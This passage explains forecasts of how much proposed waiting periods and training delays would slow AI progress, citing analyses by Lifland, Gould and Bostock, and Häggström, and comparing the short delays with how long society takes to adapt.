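Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much time these measures would gain in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A 14-day wait after every new AI model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about two months.

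Repeated waits matter more for later milestones because they add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days. They use the same forecasting model, so the two analyses aren't independent. In both, research continues during the waits with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

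A fixed wait would have a larger effect if each generation of AI could only come from the one before. With a 90-day development cycle, a 14-day wait would make each generation take 16% longer. If faster research cut the cycle to 14 days, the same wait would double it, and however fast research became, there could be no more than 26 generations a year. Laboratories can avoid most of this effect if they are allowed to keep working with older models.

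Critics such as Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, consider 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Amodei calls the six-week training delay very substantial, because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor while hardly changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

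Slowing AI research could also give everyone else time to absorb the results, but the forecast delays are short compared with the time absorption takes. Organisations took a median of 87 days to patch software flaws that attackers were already using, so two or three extra days would make little difference to them. The 126-day delay forecast from a 60-day wait would be long enough for many of those patches, but not for a clinical trial or a new factory.
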